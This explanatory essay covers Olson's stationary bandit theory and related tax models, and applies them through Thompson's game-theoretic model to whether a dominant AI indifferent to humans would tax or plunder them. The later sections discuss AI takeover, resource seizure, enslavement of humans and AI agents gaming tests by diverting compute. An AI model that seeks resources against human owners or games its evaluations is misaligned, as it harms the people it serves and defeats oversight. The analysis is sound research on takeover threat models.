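# Stationary bandit theory and whether a dominant AI would tax humans or plunder them

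## Roving bandits and stationary bandits

Stationary bandit theory is an account of why a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects may still protect them. The American economist Mancur Olson set it out in 1993 to explain how governments begin. Olson argued that a robber who can hold a territory earns more by taxing its people every year than by taking everything they have once and moving on, so he comes to protect them. Some writers now use the same reasoning to ask whether self-interest would restrain an AI that could take whatever humans have.

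The ruler in that question is a dominant AI, meaning an AI, or a united group of AIs, that humans can neither punish nor escape and that gives no weight to human welfare. An AI that cared about people would need no further reason to spare them, but under a dominant AI their safety depends on whether they are worth more to it alive and working than robbed of everything at once. Olson wrote about warlords and kings, and the argument is easiest to follow in their case.

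### Why bandits settle

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, starts from a society with no government and many thieves, whom he calls roving bandits. They move on after each theft and have no stake in what their victims produce later, so they plunder, taking all they can seize at once. The victims lose their goods and also their reason to produce more, since the next band would take that too. No single band can prevent this by holding back, because if it leaves the villagers their seed grain, another band will take it. The bandits end up poor as well, because there is soon little left to steal.

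Olson thinks the victims agree among themselves to keep the peace in small groups but not in large ones. A hunting band of 50 or 100 people contains only a few families, so each family gets a good part of the benefit of peace and notices when another stops cooperating. In a society of a million, the typical person bears the whole burden of anything he does for public order but gets only about a millionth of the benefit, so he leaves it to others, who reason the same way.

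Olson argues that order in large societies comes from the strongest robber. A bandit leader who seizes a territory and stays becomes a stationary bandit, who keeps other robbers out and takes a regular share of what the people there produce. Keeping other robbers out comes first because he cannot collect what they have already stolen. It also leaves his subjects with one thief instead of an unknown number.

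He also gives up plunder for tax, which here means a regular taking of part of output by a ruler who owes nothing in return. People who know they will keep something of the harvest have a reason to plant one. To put invented numbers on it, say that villagers who expect to lose everything grow ten sacks of grain, in plots they can hide, while villagers who expect to keep half grow a hundred. A roving band passing through gets ten sacks at most. The settled bandit gets fifty, and he gets them again the next year. (The share he would actually choose has an exact answer in Olson's theory, and it is not a modest one.)

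His wish to keep the fifty sacks coming explains the rest of his behaviour. He forbids anyone to kill or maim his subjects, because dead subjects pay no tax. Once people trust him to take only his usual share, they save and invest, which later raises both their income and his receipts. He even provides public goods, such as flood defences or safe roads, which benefit everyone in the territory whether or not they helped to pay. He spends on them as long as they bring in more tax than they cost him.

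Olson called this motive an encompassing interest, meaning a stake in a society's total income large enough that the ruler loses noticeably when that income falls. A pickpocket makes his city a little poorer by frightening off trade, but his share of that loss is too small for him to notice. A ruler who collects a third of all income bears a third of any fall in it and gains a third of any rise, so he has reason to care about his people's income even if he is indifferent to them. Olson called the result "the first blessing of the invisible hand", after the economist Adam Smith's phrase for the way traders serve others while seeking their own profit.

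Höijer (2004), in *Theft by Bandits and Taxation by Kings*, objects that Olson does not explain how one bandit gets rid of the others, because competitive theft can itself be an equilibrium that no robber gains by leaving on his own. This seems a serious criticism of a theory about the origin of states. It matters less for the AI version, which assumes a monopoly from the start and needs only Olson's account of how a robber behaves once he has no rivals.

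### Feng Yu-hsiang and the White Wolf

Olson says he came upon the idea by chance while reading about a Chinese warlord. In the 1920s, men with private armies controlled much of China, taxed it heavily and kept much of the proceeds for themselves. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for suppressing bandits and had defeated the large army of a roving bandit nicknamed White Wolf. Most people in Feng's domain apparently much preferred him to the roving bandits. This puzzled Olson, since Feng stole from them continuously while the bandits stole and left. He developed the theory to explain this preference. Under Feng, a farmer could count on keeping whatever was left after tax.

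The example simplifies the history. White Wolf (Bai Lang in Chinese) became a bandit around 1911 and was dead by the end of August 1914, according to The China Project's *White Wolf* (2022), so nobody in the 1920s was choosing between the two men. Many peasants also admired him, and a folk song praised him for robbing the rich and helping the poor, although his troops massacred people in the north-western town of Taozhou.

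Feng was an unusual warlord. The Association for Asian Studies' *A Tale of Two Warlords* describes disciplined troops who paid for what they requisitioned and rarely abused civilians, which would have made him popular under most theories. Zhang Zongchang, the essay's other warlord, also held a territory, governing Shandong province from 1925 to 1928. In those three years he and his soldiers destroyed its economy, printed its currency until the notes were nearly worthless, and drove the peasants to form a militia against them. Olson's reply is that a warlord who may lose his province next year has a roving bandit's reasons to strip it. That is fair, but it makes the benefit of a settled ruler depend on how long he expects to stay. Feng and White Wolf are therefore better treated as an illustration of the theory than as a test of it.

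A better test comes from the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. In *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2024) studied villages that a rebel group, the FDLR, used to tax. In 2009 the Congolese army drove the rebels out of the villages and into the surrounding forest. From there they could no longer collect taxes, but they could still raid, and they began to pillage the people they had taxed. In the targeted villages, the yearly rate of kidnapping rose by 24 percentage points, of rape by 18 and of plunder by 10, and the attacks went on for four to five years.

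Revenge does not explain this well, since the rebels avoided villages where the army had soldiers and used informants to find wealth. The average village now paid its taxes to state officers, and its annual bill fell from $17,902 to $10,620, but villagers suffered far more violence. One villager had told the researchers that armed groups without lasting control of a village prefer to pillage because "there is nothing for them to save."

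Roving bandits in the same region have also become stationary. In *On the origins of the state*, Sanchez de la Sierra (2017) reconstructed the history of 650 places there. In 2000, demand for electronics pushed the price of the mineral coltan from $90 to $650 a kilogram. Coltan is bulky and hard to hide, and armed groups settled at the coltan mines, taxing the output and providing security. When demand for gold jumped in 2001, they settled in the villages where the miners' families lived and spent the money, rather than at the gold mines, because miners can conceal gold. Bandits seem to become stationary when there is something they can tax.

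Higher prices left households better off only where the settled group was a local militia or, in the version Sánchez de la Sierra published in 2020, the Congolese army. Under outsiders with no ties to the population, households did not appear to benefit significantly, even though there was more wealth to share. A ruler that gives no weight to human welfare resembles the outsiders more than the militia.

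### The rancher and his cattle

Olson disliked the phrase "predatory state", which other writers used for governments of this kind. His ruler is more like a rancher, who protects his cattle and gives them water, than a wolf, which preys on elk and does nothing for them.

Olson's comparison of the ruler to a rancher explains well why the ruler protects his subjects, but it also implies that their position is very weak. The rancher waters his cattle because he means to profit from them. They have no claim on him, they cannot leave, and he alone decides how many of them there will be. A dairy farmer might be a closer comparison, since Olson's ruler lives on what his subjects produce and loses when they die, but a dairy farmer owns his herd just as completely.

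Olson's article begins with a villager in southern Italy, a monarchist, who thought that a king looks after his country as the owner of a house looks after the wiring. Olson agrees that the king will fix the wiring, but he thinks the comparison misleads. The king is like someone who owns all the wealth in the country, including its people's capacity to work, and can charge a monopoly rent on all of it. The same self-interest that makes a bandit settle down leads him to extract "the maximum possible amount". His subjects are better off than they would be under anarchy, often enormously so in Olson's opinion, though no better off than they would be under a ruler who wanted less. Olson points out that civilisation advanced for thousands of years largely under such rulers.

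### When captives are not worth keeping

Early in the article, while explaining why hunting bands had no need of governments, Olson mentions a case where the rancher's reasoning fails. Foraging peoples had little or no reason to subjugate a neighbouring tribe or keep slaves, because a captive produced too little above subsistence to make guarding him worthwhile. Subsistence is the least a person needs to stay alive and able to work. A captor or ruler benefits from the surplus, which is what a subject's output is worth to him after deducting upkeep and supervision.

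Guarding captives can use up the whole surplus they produce. Suppose a forager gathers 1.2 rations of food a day and has to eat one. Five captives then yield one spare ration a day between them. If guarding them takes one man who would otherwise have gathered 1.2 rations, the captors lose 0.2 rations a day by holding captives. If each person instead farms and produces two rations a day, the five captives yield five spare rations, the guard gives up two, and the captors gain three. Higher output per person accounts for the whole difference, since the captors are no kinder or more patient in the second case.

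Olson backs the remark with an old survey of ethnographic accounts, in which slaves are virtually absent among the simplest societies and rather common among more advanced agricultural ones. The known exception, the Northwest Coast of North America, still fits his reasoning. People there lived by fishing, hunting and gathering, yet slaves made up 7–15% of a typical community, according to *The evolution of leader–follower reciprocity*. The region had rich salmon runs, which chiefs could control, and a settled population that could not easily move away. Leland Donald's book on slavery in the region argues that the slaves' labour was important to these economies. So most foragers were protected from capture because they could produce little surplus, not because they foraged.

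Being worthless as a captive is doubtful protection, though. It gives a stronger neighbour no reason to rule you, but it also gives him no reason to keep you alive if he wants your land, and the theory doesn't provide one either.

### Why an AI would want what humans have

Writers who apply these ideas to AI worry that a powerful system could plunder people without hating them or being greedy in the way a warlord is, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. AI safety researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that very different final goals lead a capable AI to the same intermediate ones, including acquiring resources and keeping itself running. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) gives the example of an AI assigned to clean a factory, which is far more likely to succeed if it can amass the supplies it needs. The best-known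 example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which converts first the Earth and then much of the universe into them. People own land, metal and energy, and an AI strong enough to ignore their objections may find it cheaper to take these things than to buy them.

Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, accepts the concern up to this point, including the assumption that the AI gives no weight to human welfare. He disputes the usual inference that such an AI would take everything. The paperclip-making AI in his example wants zinc that humans own. It could seize all they have today, or it could let them keep working and take a share of what they produce each year. Thompson argues that a sufficiently patient AI would choose the share.

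## The tax rate a self-interested ruler chooses

Thompson's AI, like Olson's bandit, prefers a yearly share to a single seizure, but that share could be a tenth of what people produce or nearly all of it. In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996), Olson and the economist Martin McGuire worked out how large a share a ruler would take if he lived entirely on taxes and expected to hold his territory indefinitely. The ruler decides how much of his people's output to take and how much of the proceeds to spend on public goods.

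### Where revenue peaks

Both decisions affect how much there is to tax. Write Y(G) for what people would produce if the ruler spent an amount G on public goods and taxed nothing. A tax at rate t shrinks this, because people who keep less of what they make work less, invest less or hide more. McGuire (2001), in *Failures in Governance*, writes r(t) for the fraction of output that remains after this loss, so the ruler collects

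t × r(t) × Y(G).

A self-interested ruler collects nothing if the tax rate is zero or so high that people stop producing, so the best rate for him lies in between.

Finding it requires a definite form for r(t). A convenient one is (1 − t)^ε, where 1 − t is the share people keep and ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of taxable income, the percentage by which taxable output rises when the share people keep rises by one percent. Hold public goods fixed for now and let A be output without any tax. Output under the tax is then A(1 − t)^ε, and revenue is

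R = t × A(1 − t)^ε.

Raising t gives the ruler a larger share of a smaller output. Revenue peaks where these two effects cancel, which is where the derivative of R with respect to t equals zero:

A(1 − t)^ε − εtA(1 − t)^(ε − 1) = 0.

Dividing through by A(1 − t)^(ε − 1) leaves 1 − t − εt = 0, and therefore

t = 1/(1 + ε).

This is the revenue-maximising tax rate. It does not depend on A, so a rich population and a poor one with the same elasticity pay the same rate.

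Suppose A is 100 units and ε is 1. The rate is then 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. People keep half of what they make, so output falls to 100 × 0.5 = 50 units, and the ruler and his subjects get 25 each. At a rate of 60%, output would be 40 and he would collect 24. At 40%, output would be 60, he would again collect 24, and his subjects would keep 36. Raising the rate from 40% to 50% therefore gains him one unit and leaves his subjects with 11 fewer.

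The same calculation for other elasticities, with A still at 100, gives these results:

| Elasticity (ε) | Tax rate | Output | Ruler takes | Subjects keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 44.4 | 14.8 | 29.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 66.9 | 53.5 | 13.4 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 95.5 | 94.5 | 0.9 |

Economists often assume an elasticity of around 0.25 for taxpayers in rich countries today, so the 80% row is not far-fetched. Output is highest in the bottom row, where the subjects are poorest. People who would go on working for almost nothing get almost nothing, and what protects the others is their readiness to produce less when they keep less. They don't have to organise for this to work, since each of them only has to decide that the extra hour isn't worth it. (A ruler who can see everything his subjects produce can take more than this formula allows.)

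The threat of lost output can also fail to limit the tax rate. In *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, McGuire (2015) lets people choose how long to work and finds that a tax may make them work more, because they try to make up the lost income. The selfish ruler then collects a larger share of a larger output.

Olson thought real rulers had behaved as the theory predicts. He cites the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain, who collected all they could, and the Roman Empire, which he thought ended up taxing at or beyond the revenue-maximising rate. He gives no elasticities for any of them, so the examples show little more than that these rulers wanted as much as they could get.

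### The reciprocal rule for public goods

The ruler's second decision is how much to spend on public goods. He keeps the tax revenue left after that spending, t × r(t) × Y(G) − G. Because he pays the whole cost of a flood defence but receives only the fraction t of the income it adds, he stops spending when the last unit spent raises total income by 1/t.

In Olson's example the ruler takes one-third of all income, so he spends a dollar only if it raises the country's income by at least three dollars. A drain that costs a dollar and adds $2.50 would be well worth digging for the country, but he wouldn't dig it because he would get back only 83 cents.

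A ruler who taxes at 80% keeps spending on public goods such as roads and drains until another dollar adds only $1.25 to total output. One who taxes at 99% builds nearly everything worth building, so the ruler with the highest tax rate in the table also maintains public goods best. His encompassing interest, meaning his large share of total output, gives him a strong reason to increase it, but his subjects keep only about 1% of what the public goods add.

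The people cannot easily make up for what a less greedy ruler neglects, either. Azfar and McGuire, in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, imagine an autocrat who lets one region have its own democratic government, free to tax and build as it likes for the good of its people. They prove that this government would do nothing. If the autocrat already takes the revenue-maximising third, collecting one more dollar in tax lowers the region's income by three dollars and the public goods it buys raise income by three, so income is unchanged and the people have paid an extra dollar.

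### Why a majority taxes less

A ruling group whose members also work for a living has more to lose from high taxes than an autocrat has. Both lose revenue when output falls, but the group's members lose earnings as well. If they earn a fraction F of all market income and tax everyone at rate t, McGuire and Olson put their total share of output at

S = F + (1 − F)t.

The rulers keep all of their own earnings, since the tax they pay comes back to them, and they tax everyone else at rate t. For an autocrat, F is zero, so S equals t.

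In the example with A = 100 and ε = 1, leaving aside the cost of public goods, the autocrat chose a tax rate of 50%. A ruling group that earns a fifth of market income does best at 37.5%, which gives it about 31 units, compared with 30 at the autocrat's rate. A ruling group that earns half of market income does best with no tax, which leaves it with 50 units. At the autocrat's rate it would have 37.5 units, 12.5 from after-tax earnings and 25 from tax revenue.

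McGuire and Olson call such a group a super-encompassing interest. It earns so much of a society's income that it would lose more than it gained by taxing others for its own benefit. It therefore taxes only to pay for public goods, which it provides at the ideal level. People outside the group do as well as people inside it, even if nobody in the group cares about them.

The result for super-encompassing interests depends on the rulers paying the same tax rate as everyone else, a condition that McGuire's 2015 paper makes explicit. An AI that produced most of a society's output would not meet this condition if it taxed humans and exempted its own production. However productive it was, it would lose only tax revenue when human output fell, so it would have the same reasons for restraint as an autocrat.

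Modern data do not fit the prediction about majorities well. In *An Olsonian puzzle*, Dourado compared government spending with democracy scores in 162 countries and found that more democratic countries have larger public sectors. He estimates that a country of average wealth would spend about 24.5% of national income under a complete autocracy and 37.5% under a complete democracy. Some of the difference is spending on public goods, while the theory concerns what rulers transfer to themselves. But pensions and benefits that go to a majority of voters are such transfers, so this seems to be evidence against the theory, at least as an account of modern democracies.

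### What subjects can expect

The derivation supports Olson's claim that a secure autocrat raises taxes until a further increase would reduce his revenue. It doesn't show that his subjects are still better off than under anarchy, as Olson also claims, because the formula 1/(1 + ε) leaves out what bandits would have left people with. For that claim he relies on his judgement that the gains from order are "colossal". In the example, subjects keep 25 units when ε = 1 and 13.4 when ε = 0.25, so he is right only if bandits would have left them with less than that in each case. Skaperdas (2011), in *Proprietary Public Finance*, observes that McGuire and Olson's model is static and contains no formal argument that a stationary bandit is better than a roving one.

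### When people must invest before the ruler taxes

McGuire and Olson's ruler announces a tax rate before his subjects decide how much to produce, and he then collects exactly that rate. In Acemoglu's *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States* (2005), people instead invest first in each period. The ruler then sets the tax and decides how much to spend on the next period's public goods. Finally, people may hide some of their output from him, but they lose a fraction δ (delta) of whatever they hide.

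Once people have invested, only their ability to hide what they have restrains the ruler. If he taxes above δ, everyone hides everything, and if he taxes below it, he gives up revenue, so he taxes at exactly δ. A low δ means that people lose little by hiding, which makes the ruler weak. When δ is 1, hiding destroys everything people hide, so nothing limits what he can take.

That strongest ruler ends up with nothing, because people foresee that he would take all their output and so they invest nothing. He would be richer if someone had limited his power beforehand. In Acemoglu's model, the limit he would prefer is α (alpha), the weight of public goods in production. The elasticity of output, ε, equals (1 − α)/α in that model, so α equals 1/(1 + ε), the same tax rate that Olson's ruler wants. With an elasticity of 1, it is 50%, as before. Only Olson's ruler gets this rate, because people believe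 he will stop there.

Too tight a limit on the tax rate also does damage, since a ruler who expects to collect nothing next year has no reason to build anything this year. If the elasticity is again 1 and the cost of public goods rises with the square of the amount provided, Acemoglu's formulas imply that citizens would choose a limit of 25%, output would be highest at 33%, and the ruler would prefer 50%. Citizens would set the limit above zero to give the ruler a stake in their output.

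No court can hold an autocrat to his word, so his subjects can never fully believe his promises, and Olson calls his own model "somewhat too sanguine" for that reason. Acemoglu's basic model doesn't allow a ruler to earn their trust by keeping to his tax rate year after year, because it assumes that both sides respond only to the present state of the economy. Acemoglu also argues that citizens, who each decide for themselves, have no credible way of punishing the ruler. But they may deter him without intending to. Farmers who saw him take the whole crop last year will plant less this year out of caution, and a ruler who cared about later harvests would count that loss before he seized anything. Acemoglu's result therefore seems to matter most when the ruler is short-sighted or his subjects have no record to judge him by.

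Acemoglu finds that citizens will willingly pay high taxes if they can replace the ruler easily, both sides are patient, and the ruler spends enough of the money on public goods. Acemoglu thinks this case resembles the rich democracies, and it would help explain Dourado's figures. It would not apply to a dominant AI, because its subjects by definition cannot remove it.

### When order leaves people worse off

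In *A Model of a Predatory State* (Moselle and Polak, 2001), rulers who extort taxes for their own ends can leave both output and popular welfare lower than under anarchy or organised banditry. These rulers may well provide public goods, such as protection, but they choose the kinds that raise revenue, and the change in taxes can cost people more than the goods are worth to them.

Suppose villagers in the hills produce 50 units, and tax collectors take only 10 because the villages are hard to reach. The ruler then builds a road. Output rises to 60, but the collectors can now reach every farm and take half. The ruler's revenue rises from 10 to 30 while the villagers' income falls from 40 to 30, so the road leaves them worse off even though it raises output.

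Olson's argument excludes this because he assumes that public goods change how much a ruler collects but not his best tax rate. Moselle and Polak let taxes change along with what the ruler provides. The working-paper version (Moselle and Polak 1997) reaches similarly pessimistic conclusions for a long-lived king whose taxes people learn to expect, so their result does not depend on the king being about to lose his throne.

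Skaperdas's worked example reaches the same outcome by a different route. Each producer divides his time between guarding his goods and making them, and the fraction of time he spends guarding is also the fraction of his output he saves from bandits. He does best by splitting his time equally, which lets him make half a unit and keep half of that, a quarter of a unit. In a population of 100, people turn to banditry until bandits get no more than producers keep. This happens when there are 50 bandits and 50 producers, with a total output of 25 units.

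When a single ruler takes over and hires 20 guards, the bandits disappear, 80 people produce, and output rises to 40. If producers can resist him exactly as well as they resisted bandits, each still ends up with a quarter of a unit, and the ruler keeps the entire gain of 15. The people living under him get no benefit from the order he imposes, much as in eastern Congo under armed groups with no local ties.

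If the ruler is better at extraction than the bandits were, his subjects are worse off than they were under anarchy. If the share of output that guarding saves is only the square of the share of time spent on it, guarding half the time saves a quarter of the output. A producer then does best by guarding two-thirds of the time. He makes a third of a unit and keeps four-ninths of it, which is 4/27, or about 0.15, compared with 0.25 under anarchy.

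Olson's ruler again differs by keeping to a tax rate, which lets his subjects put their effort into producing. Skaperdas's ruler takes whatever his strength allows, and his subjects waste effort resisting him. Guarding output against a dominant AI would be useless, which would save people the time they now spend on it. But they would keep only what the AI chose to leave them after they had done the work, so they would have a reason to work only if they believed it would leave them something.

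## Thompson's model of a superintelligence facing humans

Thompson's claim that a patient AI would settle for a yearly share is part of a longer argument about how much protection humans can lose before an AI takes everything. Thompson circulated the paper in November 2025, and a version dated June 2026 has almost the same abstract. Thompson works through four cases, considering in each whether the AI would pay for the zinc it wants or take it. He starts with an AI that humans can punish, then removes the humans' protections one at a time.

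Thompson models each case as a game in the economist's sense, with a list of the moves open to each side and a payoff for every outcome. The model uses letters for the payoffs instead of numbers and assumes only which are larger than which.

### Humans who can punish

In the mildest case, a government is still strong enough to punish the AI. The AI moves first and either buys zinc at the market price or steals it. If it steals, humans can do nothing or spend resources to punish it. Punishment means taking the zinc back and then fining the AI, limiting its electricity and computing power, or cutting its internet access. The AI does best if it steals and humans do nothing, less well if it buys, and worst if it steals and humans punish it.

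Humans also lose something by punishing the AI, so they will do it only if they would lose more from the theft. Suppose they lose 6 units by punishing it. If the AI is considering stealing zinc worth 10, it can expect punishment, so it buys the zinc instead. If the zinc is worth only 4, humans would lose more by punishing the theft than by ignoring it, so the AI steals. Thompson accepts this result, because societies tolerate some crime when catching every thief would cost too much, and he thinks humans may sensibly tolerate some theft by AIs. His game is played only once, so it doesn't cover an AI that steals 4 units every day. Humans would presumably punish one of those thefts at a loss to prevent many later ones.

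Thompson concludes that incentives work on an AI even if nobody understands its goal. Whatever the AI wants, it will get more of it by choosing the means that lose it the fewest resources. If humans would really carry out a punishment for stealing, the AI will lose less by buying.

### Humans who can leave

Thompson then considers several equally strong AIs, each controlling an area and too strong for any government to punish. People can move some of their zinc production from one area to another, which gives the local AI a reason to skim, Thompson's word for taking little enough that people stay. The game repeats without end, and people follow a grim trigger strategy, in which they leave for good if the AI plunders them even once. The threat is credible because the AI next door takes less than a plunderer does. The local AI can therefore take one large haul followed by small ones from whatever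 production stays behind, or it can take a moderate haul every period, which it will do if it is patient enough.

Thompson calls this a "market for theft" and builds on the economist Charles Tiebout's idea that towns compete for residents who can move. But only the local AI makes choices in the model. The rival takes a fixed, smaller amount, and Thompson explains in a footnote that this might be because it needs less zinc, is more benevolent or has a comparative advantage in stealing. None of these reasons involves competing for people. A rival identical to the local AI would have the same incentive to plunder the refugees when they arrived.

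People stay as long as they lose less by staying than by moving to the rival, which also takes a share. The local AI can therefore raise its own share until the two losses are nearly equal. The chance to leave does not restrain an impatient AI, which plunders people first and lets them go afterwards.

### A monopolist AI and trapped humans

People cannot escape this way if they cannot travel, if the AIs collude, or if one AI is far stronger than the rest. The situation is then Olson's, with a dominant AI as the stationary bandit and zinc as the harvest. Humans have no moves in this game, since they cannot flee and resistance only adds to their losses. The AI can trade, plunder or tax. It never trades, because taxing gets it zinc without paying. Thompson thinks the AI would want zinc from humans even if it could make zinc more efficiently itself, because its effort would be worth more elsewhere.

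Three payoffs decide between plunder and tax:

- S is what the AI gets by seizing everything now.
- T is what it gets in each period by taxing.
- s is what it gets in each later period if it plundered at the start and goes on taking everything.

Thompson expects s to be well below S, because people who have lost everything have little reason to make more zinc and perhaps no equipment left to make it with. He puts T between the two. An AI with discount factor δ (delta) values a unit of zinc one period from now at δ units today, a unit two periods from now at δ², and so on. Taxing forever is therefore worth

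T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ),

and plundering is worth

S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs/(1 − δ).

The AI taxes if taxing is worth at least as much:

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, which rearranges to Thompson's condition,

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The same condition is perhaps easier to read in another form:

S − T ≤ (T − s) × δ/(1 − δ).

An AI that plunders gains S − T today and loses T − s in every later period. Multiplying T − s by δ/(1 − δ) gives the present value of all those later losses.

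Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. Plunder then gains the AI 60 today and costs it 30 in every later period. Thompson's condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so the AI taxes if δ is at least 2/3:

| Discount factor | Value of taxing | Value of plundering |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 80 | 110 |
| 2/3 | 120 | 120 |
| 9/10 | 400 | 190 |

If a period is a year, the AI does not need much patience. A discount factor of 2/3 corresponds to an interest rate of 50%, and most human investors would accept far less. Thompson expects an AI to be more patient than any human, since a mind with backup copies need not die. But the less the tax brings in, the more patient the AI has to be. If T is 15 instead of 40, δ has to be at least 85/90, or about 0.94, an interest rate of about 6%. If T is no larger than s, no amount of patience makes taxing better than plundering.

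Thompson extends the reasoning to harm the AI causes by accident. A patient monopolist whose factories pollute would limit the pollution to a level its taxpayers can sustain, because it would otherwise destroy its own income.

He also suggests that the monopolist might commit itself to a fixed tax schedule, due process before any seizure, or a cap on its share, since people who felt safe would produce more. The strongest ruler in Acemoglu's model would welcome such a limit, but someone else has to impose it, and nobody can impose one on a dominant AI. The AI would have to persuade people that it could not or would never change its mind, and Thompson does not explain how. This problem also affects the basic result, because the AI can collect T only from people who trust it to take no more.

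### An AI with one chance to take

The last AI Thompson describes can take from humans only once. It is one of many AIs with insecure claims to the same zinc, none of which expects to hold it for long. Such an AI seems to have all of a roving bandit's reasons to plunder, but Thompson draws on African economic history to argue that it might not.

*Trading with Bandits* (Leeson, 2007) studies the caravans that bought ivory, rubber and beeswax from villages in the interior of west central Africa in the later nineteenth century. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people. The traders controlled the supply of guns to the interior, so they were usually stronger than the villagers and could have robbed them. Refusing to deal with violent traders would not have protected the villagers, because they could not move away and the caravans could always come back.

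The villagers could control how much there was to steal. Ivory, rubber and wax have to be collected before anyone can carry them off, so villagers kept little in store and collected more only after a trader had paid them. A European traveller reported that traders then waited "months and years" for their goods. The traders could not easily take back their advance payments, since these were mostly alcohol, tobacco and cloth, which people soon used up. Robbing such a village brought in less than staying at home, while paying in advance and returning later brought in more than either, if the trader was willing to wait.

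In Thompson's version, humans move first and decide whether to produce a large surplus of zinc or only enough for their own subsistence. The AI can then steal, trade or ignore them. Write E for what the AI gets from trade and I for what it gets by ignoring humans and doing something else, and let s now be the yield from robbing people who live at subsistence. Thompson assumes that

S > E > I > s.

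If humans build up a surplus, the AI takes it. If they produce only enough for subsistence, robbing them is worth less to the AI than ignoring them, because it has better uses for the energy and computing power that robbery would need. It would still like to trade, but humans have nothing to sell yet, so it has to pay now and wait for the zinc. Paying in advance is worth βE, where E is the value of trading without a wait and β (beta) is the discount factor for the wait. Suppose E is 30, the value of ignoring humans (I) is 20, and the value of robbing them at subsistence (s) is 10. The AI then pays as long as β is at least 20/30. A less patient AI ignores humans, who stay at subsistence.

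In Thompson's model, humans keep their side of the bargain because the AI would otherwise seize what little they have. This result is doubtful because his payoffs leave out the work of producing the zinc they owe. If people at subsistence would rather lose what the AI could seize than do that work, they do better to use up the advance and produce nothing, and an AI that foresees this will not give them the advance. Having little to seize protects people from plunder, but it also leaves the AI little to take as punishment when they default. The creditors Leeson describes could at least seize people and livestock, and one trader took ten men and ten goats from a chief to clear a debt.

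Seizing people is a larger problem for the argument than that one case suggests. Leeson found that credit did little to protect villages from traders who wanted slaves, because a village cannot keep its stock of people low. References to credit are rare in the first half of the century, when slaves were the main trade, and common in the second half, after Portugal had banned slave exports from Angola and then slavery itself. In Thompson's model the AI can steal only zinc, but an AI that had any use for human labour could seize the labourers and force them to work.

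Leeson's villagers had two other advantages that humans might lack. Caravans competed for their goods, and he expects a monopoly caravan could have paid them barely more than they earned at subsistence. Some villages also held their wealth in cattle or slaves, which they could not hide. They charged every visiting trader a tribute, so that payments from patient traders could cover the losses caused by violent ones. If there were only one AI, humans would have no other traders from whom to recover their losses.

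Thompson's two rankings also conflict. In the monopoly case he assumes S > T > s > E, which means that continued theft after the first plunder (s) yields more than trade (E). In the credit case he assumes that trade yields more than robbing people at subsistence. The credit result needs this order, because an AI that got 10 from theft and only 5 from trade would take the 10 and leave. Thompson could reply that s stands for different things in the two cases, since plundered people in the monopoly case may still produce more than subsistence. The simplest repair is to rank trade above post-plunder theft in both cases. The monopoly result would still hold, because it only requires tax to yield more than either.

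His payoffs for humans are harder to repair. Thompson writes that humans do worse in each successive case, but in the credit case they get the same payoff as under enforceable law, the highest in the model. Even humans the AI ignores do better than those who lose part of their zinc to it. Taken literally, this means people would be better off under an AI that can rob them once than under one that rules them permanently, the opposite of Olson's view of bandits. The reason seems to be that humans can choose how much to produce in the credit case, while Thompson gives them no choices in the monopoly case.

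### Three failures at once

Thompson concludes that an AI would plunder humans without limit only if humans could not punish it, humans had nowhere else to go, and the AI was short-sighted. He therefore thinks the usual argument that a powerful, misaligned AI means doom is incomplete.

The three safeguards are less independent than this suggests. In Thompson's second case, the chance to leave protects people only from an AI that is already patient. Under a dominant AI, punishment and escape have failed by definition, so only patience can protect people, and only if T is larger than s. Thompson's list should include a fourth condition, that taxing humans is worth more to the AI than plundering them, which he instead builds into the payoffs.

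Thompson also considers the possibility that the AI enslaves people, which he treats as a form of the monopoly case. A patient owner would give its slaves food, healthcare and education as long as these raised what it could extract from them over time, and it would not torture them if torture lowered their output. Thompson says this would protect them from "gratuitous cruelty", but the protection is narrow because the same reasoning favours any cruelty that increases the owner's net gain.

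The other is a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing humans have. It has little reason to rob them, but it may still ruin their surroundings while pursuing something else. Thompson suggests that humans could pay it to stop, following the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people who can bargain easily will settle such harms by payment. The worse the harm, the more humans would offer. But it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that wants nothing they have, and a dominant AI could take anything it did want.

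Bargaining also requires that the buyer cannot get the same thing for less elsewhere. The essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* illustrates this with the billionaire Bernard Arnault. He would pay $77 for an Oreo cookie only if he would get more than $77 worth of pleasure from it and could not buy one for less from anybody else.

### Where the payoffs come from

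Thompson assumes that tax brings in more than continued plunder. He does not derive this from how much people can produce or how they respond to losing it. The tax formula with elasticity ε can supply part of that derivation. If ε is 1 and untaxed output is 100, people who expect the AI to take half will produce 50, so T is 25. Once they have produced it, the AI could seize all 50 instead, so S is 50. If people then stop producing anything it can take, s is zero, and Thompson's condition requires δ to be at least 25/50, or one half.

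If ε is 0.25, the AI takes 80% of an output of 66.9. Plunder would add only the 13.4 units that people would otherwise keep, so the AI's patience, δ, must be at least 13.4/66.9, or about 0.2, for it to spare them. In general, when s is zero, the minimum δ equals the share of output that people keep. An AI that already takes nearly everything people make therefore needs very little patience to spare them, but people also gain the least from its restraint in that case.

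Stored wealth raises the threshold for δ. If people with an elasticity of 1 also own goods worth 150 units, S rises to 200 while T stays at 25, and δ has to be at least 0.875.

Other economists have derived an AI's incentives directly from production, though for weaker AIs. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, describes an economy in which firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. The agents care about the firm's profit but also about a score of their own, which they can raise by diverting capacity to things like passing a test without doing the work behind it. This diversion leaves firms with less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which discourages further diversion.

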